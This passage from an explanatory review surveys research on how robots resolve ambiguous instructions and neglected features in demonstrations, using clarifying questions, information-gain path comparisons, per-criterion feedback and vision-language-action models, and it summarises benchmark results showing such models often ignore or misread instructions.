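| User | Attention to the laptop (β) | Weight on the laptop (w) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, but was too busy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attended, but doesn't care | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cares a lot, attended a little | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cares less, attended closely | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

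More demonstrations of the same kind would improve the robot's estimate of the product but never separate its two factors. The robot can't change what the user wants, but it can direct her attention. If it asks her to think about the laptop and her distance from it still varies widely across demonstrations, she probably doesn't care about that distance.

### Finding the gap and naming it

ASQ looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. What counts as a lot is different for a mug's tilt than for its distance from a person, so for each feature the researchers simulate users who attend to it and users who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each group. Suppose the variance in distance to the laptop across a real user's demonstrations is nine times as probable among simulated users who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it. If both explanations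 started out equally likely, there is a 90% probability that she ignored it.

The software makes this calculation for every combination of features she might have ignored. Four features have 16 combinations and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. This also prevents needless questions, but a user who cares about the apple won't get a chance to say so.

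The robot then tells the user which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. ASQ fits one set of preference weights to the old and new demonstrations together. It assumes that the user paid high attention to everything except the laptop in the old demonstrations, and high attention to the laptop but low attention to the rest in the new ones. Otherwise, a user who let the mug tilt while she concentrated on the laptop would seem not to mind spills.

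### Did targeted demonstrations help?

In simulation, a user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five targeted ones. When the user had ignored one feature, ASQ learned a better reward than robots that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as a robot told from the start which feature was ignored. ASQ still had an advantage with two ignored features, but its size depended on which two. There was little to gain when the ignored feature was the mug's height above the table, because paths that satisfied the other three preferences could happen to keep the mug low too.

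Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. The robot asked for demonstrations either without guidance, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues measured how much the demonstrations changed the learned reward, on a scale where 0 is the worst available path and 1 is the best.

| Before the demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward |
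|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its own path | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the alternatives, though all the changes were small. Most of the benefit seems to come from the attention values rather than from better demonstrations. When the researchers fitted the named-feature demonstrations without these values, the reward fell by 0.017. When they used the values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They reasonably argue that a robot may assume that a person is attending to the laptop only if it has asked them to. Participants who only saw the robot's path often misidentified the neglected feature, while those who heard the feature's name nearly always reported emphasizing it.

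Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. Five participants preferred hearing the feature's name and five preferred seeing the robot's path, some of them because the path gave them something concrete to correct.

The experiments did not test the distinction that motivates the method, between attending to a relevant feature and caring about it, because the researchers told participants to care about all four features and the simulated users also cared about all four. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. That question would take a second to answer and might make many demonstrations unnecessary.

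### Which two paths should the robot show?

ASQ asks for another demonstration from someone who already found demonstrating difficult. Its successor, which Merker and colleagues present in *Asking Smarter Questions*, offers her a choice between two paths instead. A choice yields at most one bit, so the pair has to be a good one. The robot picks the pair with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

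H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the user's answer. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if it knew her preference weights. A good question therefore has an answer the robot can't predict now but could predict if it knew what she wanted.

The table compares the three explanations for the curved path in the two-path example, assuming they are equally likely and β = 3. The middle columns show how often the user would pick the first path under each explanation when the paths differ by one unit in each feature mentioned.

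| First path or second path | Wants the mug away from the laptop | Wants the mug near the person | Likes curves | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved or straight | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Farther from the laptop or closer, otherwise the same | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0.17 bits |
| Farther from the laptop or nearer to the person | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.48 bits |

The first question is useless because all three explanations predict the same answer. A choice between two identical paths would also score zero, because even someone with firm preferences would have to guess.

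But the calculation depends on the robot's existing beliefs. If neglectful demonstrations have made it confident that the user wants the mug near the person, it expects to learn little by asking about the person. Merker and colleagues therefore replace the unreliable estimates from the demonstrations before the robot asks its first question. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Feature | Weight estimated from demonstrations | Corrected starting belief |
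|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop, well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to the person, neglected | −0.3 ± 0.1 | All permitted values equally likely |
| Distance to an apple, irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

The researchers call the last column the informed prior. They ask a language model ten times whether the apple is irrelevant. The more often the answer is that it is, the more tightly the prior concentrates the apple's weight around zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the weight on distance to the person, so the information-gain formula selects paths that differ in that distance. The robot can also tell the user to focus on that distance when she compares the paths.

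### How much did better questions help?

The simulated tests used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each had four relevant features and four distractors. The informed prior improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information-gain queries. The abstract's "up to 30.8%" is the largest gap across the 20 configurations. It occurred after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

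A robot with the informed prior also outperformed one that aimed its questions at the neglected features but kept its original beliefs. Asking about the right feature is therefore not enough if the robot starts out confidently wrong about it. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, however, that feature loses its correct weight and the user has to teach it again.

Telling the simulated user what to focus on had mixed results. With one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Answers that consider only distance to the person don't show how to balance it against anything else. As these answers accumulate, the weight on the person grows. If it reaches 0.9, the limit of 1 on the length of the weight vector w leaves at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 for the laptop's weight, which started at 0.6. Merker and colleagues suggest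 widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

In a user study, twelve people each answered 80 questions about simulated coffee-carrying paths, with and without the informed prior and the advice on what to focus on. The prior and the advice each improved the learned reward by similar amounts (p < .001 for both), and combining them worked best. The advice also made the questions easier to answer and lowered workload from about 25 to 17, but participants did not significantly prefer having it. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", the same balancing problem that appeared in simulation.

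Neither this study nor the one on ASQ tested whether a robot can detect neglect in real people's demonstrations. In both, the researchers supplied the initial demonstrations and gave the robot the correct neglected feature.

### What carries over to "Stay away"?

Both papers address underspecified demonstrations. Neither tests an ambiguous instruction, so their results don't show how well the methods would clarify one.

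Information-gain queries should carry over most easily, because they need only a set of possible preferences and a probability for each. If "Stay away" is equally likely to mean the laptop or the person, the robot can show her one path that avoids the laptop and another that avoids the person. With the 95% reliability used above, her choice would provide 0.72 of the one bit the robot needs.

The variance test would not help with a new user who gives instructions but no demonstrations. The informed prior would also need to change. If the robot made it flat for both the laptop and the person, it would treat the two weights as unrelated and allow both to be negative, but "Stay away" means at least one must be positive. A better prior would list the possible readings, such as "laptop only", "person only" and "both", and the robot would use the user's answers to choose between them.

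A choice between paths also shows what the user prefers, which is slightly different from what her words meant. A user who said "Stay away" about herself may still pick the path that avoids the laptop when the robot asks her to focus on laptops. Her choice helps the robot learn a reward, because the robot needs to know what she wants as well as what she was talking about. The robot would make a mistake only if it concluded that her choice revealed what she had meant and stopped asking.

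### Comparisons too close to judge

A user who can't see a difference between two paths will guess or decline to answer. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid such comparisons. It trains a neural network to place short stretches of behaviour on a kind of map, moving two stretches apart if people could say which was better and closer together if people skipped the comparison. When choosing new questions, it favours pairs separated by distances at which people have usually been able to decide.

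The simplest approach is to always ask the question that people are most likely to find clear. This worked poorly, probably because the questions were too similar to each other. On a simulated dial-turning task, success was 61% with this approach and 78% with CLARIFY, which samples a wider range of questions.

Mu and colleagues mostly tested with a simulated teacher who skipped close comparisons. On the dial task, 76% of CLARIFY's questions were clear enough for this teacher to answer, compared with 32% for OPRL, a method that asks where several learned reward models disagree most. Disagreement is a poor guide here because it doesn't reflect whether the person could answer. Information gain does, as long as its model of human error is accurate.

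Real people also judged the movements of a simulated walking robot, with 100 answers in each of three runs per method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. None of these tests involved instructions or a physical robot.

Two paths can also be hard to compare because they are good in different ways. If a user cares equally about the laptop and the person, a path that spares one and a path that spares the other will seem about equally good, however different they look. CLARIFY would treat this pair as unclear, avoid others like it, and leave the skipped comparison out when it fits the reward. But "I can't decide" would be informative here, since it suggests that the user's two weights are about equal.

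### Questions that are easy to answer

Verbal questions vary in difficulty too. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) studies requests such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. The software lists each object's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations, then calculates the information gain of asking about each attribute. If there are four equally likely drinks, two red and two blue, each with a different label, asking about colour gains one bit and asking about the label gains two.

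If two attributes tie, the software picks the one people remember more easily. To find out which attributes people remember best, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's attributes. Text came first for books and drinks, colour came first for cups and trash cans, and size came last in every category.

Online participants then answered questions about scenes drawn from 120 photographed on a university campus. A language model used each answer to identify the object.

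| How the system chose its question | Correct object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Language model chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then ease of recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The free questions tended to be long and to mix several attributes. The best method asked, for example, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while one of the alternatives asked only which colour of book the user wanted. Listing the options may explain part of the gain. Terashima and colleagues also didn't test information gain without the ranking for ease, so their results don't show how much the ranking contributed.

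The test covered a single question per scene, used only scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough, and assumed that the system had detected every object correctly. It also concerned only which object the user wanted, but the approach could still help with preferences. A robot could ask, "Should I keep away from the laptop or from you?", which refers to two things the user can see. If it asked about the horizontal distance from its hand, she would have to work out what it was measuring.

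### One verdict or several?

Choosing between two paths is hardest when each is better in some respect. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one video it uses its fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. A person's choice between the videos doesn't show whether hygiene or the dropped toast decided it.

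The FPL method collects a separate verdict on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness. A language-conditioned reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and learns from these verdicts with the Bradley-Terry rule. The software then scores every recorded attempt on every criterion and trains the robot to reproduce attempts with given scores. When using the robot, the operator requests high scores.

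The researchers compared FPL with the same training on overall verdicts, using a similar number of answers for most tasks. Each robot made 20 attempts per task.

| Task on a real robot | Success with overall verdicts | Success with separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 19% | 81% |
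| Average | 34% | 75% |

The best alternative, which imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, reached 37%. The cube task favours FPL because people can't use an overall verdict to indicate which of three bowls they want this time. Without that task, the averages are 73% for FPL and 39% for overall verdicts, so most of the advantage remains.

Separate criteria also let the robot combine what it learns from different demonstrations. In one simulated task, the demonstrations included fast placements of a part on the left-hand peg but only slow placements on the right-hand peg. A robot trained with FPL learned to place the part on the right-hand peg in about a third less time than robots trained on overall verdicts.

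With FPL, people gave several verdicts after watching one pair of videos, so each verdict took less time. Torne and colleagues report that FPL was about 1.85 times faster per verdict. With roughly five verdicts per pair, as in the toast task, each pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single verdict. People wrote their own criteria in the toast task, producing 41 different labels, while the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three real tasks.

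When a user tells FPL that one path is faster and the other is safer, the robot learns to recognize speed and safety but not how much speed she would give up for safety. In the linear reward, her answers teach it the features φ but not the weights w. Asking for high scores on every criterion works when the criteria are compatible. When they conflict, someone has to choose the target scores, and Torne and colleagues name this choice as a limitation.

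Users can also make comparisons in their own words, as in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Torne and colleagues, the method first learns a shared representation of comparative language and trajectories, then uses the language to refine a single reward. A remark such as "farther from the laptop" gives both the feature and the direction of the change. In the example with three explanations for the curved path, identifying the right one takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. That would need several choices between paths, but only one such remark. "A bit farther away" would still be ambiguous, because it doesn't name the object.

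### What if the answer is ambiguous too?

Asking only helps if the user and the robot understand each other, and the study of ASQ shows how even a precise question can fail. Some participants who heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. As a result, participants' distances to the laptop varied about twice as much as they did without guidance. When the question was about the person, distances to the person varied more than four times as much. The question named the feature but left the degree open, as many instructions do. A single user may also interpret the question consistently, so the robot would see no sign that she had understood it differently from how its designers intended.

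An imperfect answer is still useful. If the robot starts with two equally likely readings and understands the answer correctly nine times out of ten, it gains about 0.53 bits of information. A second answer that agrees with the first would raise the probability of that reading from 90% to almost 99% if the errors are independent. But a user who misread the question will probably misread it the same way again, so it is better to ask in a different form. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the name of the feature.

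A verbal question and a choice between paths can each reveal what the other misses. The two users who wanted the mug kept away from the laptop, but gave that distance weights of 0.5 and 2, would both answer "From what?" with "The laptop", and no further question about the object would tell them apart. If the robot then showed them the straight and curved paths, with β = 3, the first would pick the curve 18% of the time and the second 95%. A robot that initially thought either user equally likely would be 84% sure it was serving the second after seeing the user choose the curve.

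## Do robots trained to map words directly to actions handle ambiguity better?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. It learns by imitating demonstrations, each paired with an instruction, and never computes a reward, so the demonstrators' preferences are present only in the movements it learns to copy. If a robot with a linear reward avoids the wrong object when a user says "Stay away", an engineer can find and change the weight responsible, or the robot can revise it after a push. A VLA may have billions of parameters, but none of them represents distance to the laptop, so the usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations and retrain it.

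Imitation avoids one failure of reward learning. When Ana and Ben both said "Stay away" but meant different things, and the compromise path was poor, reward learning inferred a preference for coming close from their pooled demonstrations. A VLA that reproduced those demonstrations exactly would take each one-sided path 44% of the time and the compromise 12%, giving Ana about 2.6 of her 5 points on average. Because nobody demonstrated either path, the robot would never pass close to both the laptop and the person, but it would also never find the path that keeps clear of both. A VLA that predicts a single action by minimizing squared error could do worse, since the average of a left detour and a right detour is a straight line.

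All of this assumes that the VLA uses the instruction, which several studies have called into question.

### Following the scene instead of the words

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on images and actions but no instructions, and compared it with a normally trained version on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of manipulation tasks.

| LIBERO tasks | Success with instructions | Success with images only |
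|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with a single task, so a robot can identify the task from the scene alone. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene. The bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove, and the robot can tell which only from the instruction. A robot that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, about as often as the model did without instructions.

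A model can therefore score well on a benchmark without using the instructions. The model without instructions averaged 71% over all four groups and 92% over the first three. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0%. Some produced the same actions even when given a nonsense instruction.

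The comparison in *LangForce* shows that a model can work without instructions, but not that normally trained models ignore them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this more directly by giving normally trained VLAs an empty instruction.

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, empty | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
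| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Without words, all four models did better when the scene implied the task, though by widely varying amounts. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction for object tasks, while π0.5's success rate on them fell by about two thirds without it. A fifth model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 object tasks when the instruction was empty. But an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data, so a model that fails without words may still not understand the words it normally gets.

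Changing the meaning of the instruction is a better test. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of a task, π0.5 carried out the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. The equivalent error in a reward function would be a wrong sign. The model still held information about the wording, because a simple classifier could tell from its internal activity which type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy.

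*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that π0.5 often uses an object's name to retrieve a location learned in training. When the researchers moved the requested object, the arm mostly went to the old location. OpenVLA-OFT tended to go to the same place even when the instruction named a different object. However, a version of π0.5 that Grant and colleagues trained for a real arm did follow an object that they had moved by 10 to 15 centimetres.

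A robot that can't tell what a user wants could wait instead of acting. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained VLAs an empty instruction, and all six started moving in every trial. Five often completed a task that nobody had requested. After further training to stay still, the robot no longer completed tasks when given meaningless input, but its arm didn't reliably stay still.

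### Why training allows it

Imitation penalizes a model for ignoring the instruction only as far as the instruction adds something to the scene. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on the information that actions and instructions can share once the scene is known:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the instruction for someone who can see the scene. In LIBERO's Goal group, with ten equally likely tasks, it is 3.3 bits. Suppose instead that in kitchens with a laptop on the table, 99 of 100 demonstrations come with "Stay away from the laptop" and one with "Stay close to the laptop". The entropy is then 0.08 bits. *APT* (2026) derives that the best model without access to the instruction has an average loss at most this much higher than the best model with access. In the laptop example, a model can therefore ignore the instruction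 with little increase in average loss, but it then fails the one user in a hundred who wanted the mug close to the laptop.

Lian and colleagues change the training objective to remove this shortcut. Their method, LangForce, also trains the network to predict actions from the scene alone, then rewards it for making the following quantity large:

log [P(action | scene, instruction) ÷ P(action | scene)]

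Suppose the laptop and the person are on opposite sides, and half of all demonstrations go around each. If "Stay away from the laptop" raises the probability of the laptop detour from 0.5 to 0.95, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.64. If Ana and Ben both say only "Stay away", the probability remains 0.5 and the logarithm is zero. The objective trains the network to use words that distinguish one behaviour from another, but the network can't learn a distinction from words that don't contain it.

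On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. The four tasks had clear instructions, such as "Put carrot on plate", so the gain doesn't show how the robot would handle ambiguous ones.

### Rewording causes a separate failure

VLAs can also fail when an instruction is clear but unfamiliar. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests them with instructions that reword the action, the object or both while leaving the task unchanged. Success fell by 22 to 52 percentage points across seven VLA configurations. Renaming objects lowered success the most, even when the new names were simple synonyms.

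These instructions are not ambiguous, and researchers have to take care to keep them that way. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) used a language model to generate paraphrases but required "the bowl" to stay equally vague, because specifying which bowl would change the task. Rewording and ambiguity can also affect a score in opposite ways. A robot that ignores instructions is perfectly robust to rewording, so paraphrase tests are informative only where the robot can't infer the task from the scene. The LIBERO-Para tasks meet this condition because they come from the Goal group.

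Kim and colleagues found that in 80–96% of failures the robot took a substantially different path instead of slightly missing the right one, and concluded that rewording disrupts how the model identifies the task. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the network usually preserves the meaning, but the part that generates actions fails to use it correctly. They compared the movement a model proposed for a reworded instruction with its movements for the ten original instructions. The closest match was the right task in 94% of cases for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance.

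Yin and Zhang's most striking experiment supports this less well than they claim. They replaced VLA-Adapter's internal representation of the reworded sentence with that of the original sentence, and success rose from 60% to 96%. But this gives the model the original instruction in another form, so success would rise even if rewording had erased the meaning. A second experiment is more convincing. They used eight tasks to find the typical shifts that rewording causes in the representation, then removed those shifts for two other tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 trials, although the correction contained no information about which task was right.

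Their remedy, semantic re-binding, uses a separate language network that processes the instruction without the image. The researchers then retrain the action-generating part from scratch, using only the original wording, to combine this network's output with the scene.

| Model | Success on reworded instructions, before | After re-binding |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 70.9% |
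| π0.5 | 73.6% | 75.6% |

In a small test on a real robot, six tasks shared one arrangement of objects. The original VLA-Adapter made the same movement for every instruction and never succeeded. With re-binding, it succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with new wording.

Robots that use an explicit reward can also be affected by rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language models can score the same robot trajectory differently when the task is reworded. Models trained specifically to give rewards were more stable than general-purpose ones.

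### Teaching a VLA to ask

AmbResVLM put a clarifying step in front of a separate robot policy, while *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) built the ambiguity check into the VLA itself. A planner turns the instruction into a short standard goal, such as "grasp red block". Another module lists the objects in view with their positions, and the network divides its attention among them according to how well each fits the goal. If nearly all the attention goes to one block, the robot acts, but if it is split between two, its entropy is high and the robot asks for clarification. The part that moves the arm receives only the result of this matching, not the original instruction, so it can't bypass the check.

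Darabi and Trivedi wrote their own benchmark for ambiguity, with 1,200 clear and 1,200 ambiguous instructions. In a scene with two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple, "pick up the blue block" is clear and "get the red one" is ambiguous. A robot passes an ambiguous case if it asks before picking anything up.

| System | Asked when the instruction was ambiguous | Picked the right object when it was clear |
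|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9% | 74% |
| ProGAL-VLA without training to match goals to objects | 42% | 82% |
| ProGAL-VLA | 81% | 89% |

The comparison with OpenVLA is of little use, because that model had no mechanism for detecting ambiguity, while ProGAL-VLA had one and also trained on the benchmark's own training data. The middle row is more useful, since it shows that learning to match goals to objects nearly doubled the rate of appropriate questions. ProGAL-VLA handled 89% of clear instructions correctly without asking a question, so it asked needlessly about at most 11%. AmbResVLM, by contrast, flagged most clear instructions as ambiguous, though it was tested on different scenes.

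The design suits instructions that could refer to several objects, and Darabi and Trivedi say they left other kinds of ambiguity for later work. For "Laptop", all the attention would go to the laptop, so the entropy would be low and the robot wouldn't ask whether to approach or avoid it. The robot could also miss the ambiguity in "Stay away". If the planner fills in the missing object and outputs "avoid laptop", the matching step finds exactly one laptop and reports no ambiguity. The benchmark also counts asking the question as success, so it doesn't test whether the robot can use the answer.

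### How gentle is "gentle"?

Words such as "gently" leave open the degree of a preference. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, place such words on a scale that the robot learns from demonstrations. A network reduces each demonstration to one number, z, and a second network learns to reproduce the movement from z and the robot's sensor readings. During training, a penalty keeps the scale even:

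penalty = (|z₁ − z₂| − β · d)²

Here d is the average distance between two demonstrations at matching moments, and β is a constant the software learns. Suppose a robot wipes a table, pressing harder the lower it moves. If the gentlest wipe is 10 centimetres higher than the firmest, a wipe 2.5 centimetres above the firmest should lie a quarter of the way along the scale from firmest to gentlest.

A person labels only the two ends of z's range, for example "firm" and "gentle". When the user speaks, a language model receives her words, the two labels and the current value of z, and picks a new value. Its prompt defines "slightly more" as a change of 10–20% of the range and "much more" as 30–40%. If z runs from 0 (gentle) to 1 (firm) and is currently 0.5, "a bit more firmly" would raise it to between 0.6 and 0.7.

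Robledo and colleagues tested this on two tasks of their own: wiping in simulation, with 30 demonstrations, and folding a T-shirt with a real arm, with 15. TacStyle came closest to the intended style in both. Models that took the words as direct input did about as well only when the researchers labelled every style in the training data, and did worst when only the two extremes were labelled. When told several times to fold "a bit more loosely" or "a bit more tightly", those models also settled on similar folds in both cases, while TacStyle kept moving in the requested direction.

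The scale ties "gently" to the gentlest demonstration, not to what a particular user means by it, so two users who say it get the same wipe even if one would like more pressure. If that user wants 0.4 and the robot starts at 0, she has to ask for "a bit more" about three times. The robot could then store 0.4 for next time, which would again give it a number that people can inspect and correct.

A language model wrote all the requests in the test, and real users may be less consistent. The method also handles only one scale at a time, so it can't handle "wipe firmly but slowly", an example Robledo and colleagues give. z sets how hard the robot presses but doesn't represent how much that matters to the user.

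### Can a VLA follow a preference it has been told?

Most tests of VLAs check whether the robot does the right task, but a preference concerns how it does the task. The most direct evidence on that comes from *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which collected 684 failed attempts from five VLAs in simulation. For each failure, a vision-language model wrote a specific correction, such as where to grasp the object, and a version with the advice reversed. The robot tried again from the same starting position with one or the other added to its instruction.

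The robots recovered from 10% of failures with the right advice and from 8% with the opposite advice. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models, including the one trained with LangForce. Retrying with different random noise and no advice worked 21% of the time, although this comparison is less fair because the attempts with advice kept the noise from the failed attempt.

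Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. A typical demonstration has one instruction for its whole length, such as "put the carrot on the plate", so the network can learn which task the words identify but not how they should affect the movement. When the researchers added descriptions of each stage to the same demonstrations, the share of trials in which the robots moved in the direction specified by a correction rose from 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to 84%. Better labels can therefore make a VLA more responsive without new demonstrations. But none of the models was reliable on SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark Park and colleagues built so that success depends on instructions about how to perform a task. One of its tasks is to follow a specified path around a transparent barrier, which is similar to carrying a mug around a laptop.

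These instructions were clear. If a VLA can't reliably follow "go around the left side", its response to "Stay away" reveals little about how it interprets ambiguity. None of these studies gave a VLA and a robot with an explicit reward the same ambiguous instructions from the same users, so they don't show which approach learns preferences better. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a new benchmark for personalized manipulation, may make such comparisons easier.

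A VLA also has no obvious place to store a learned preference. The simplest solution would be to add "and keep away from the laptop" to every later instruction, but extra text can lower the success rate. When Park and colleagues had a second model continually add guidance about the next step, the success rate fell by 13 percentage points for general VLAs and by 17 for the two designed to follow instructions better.
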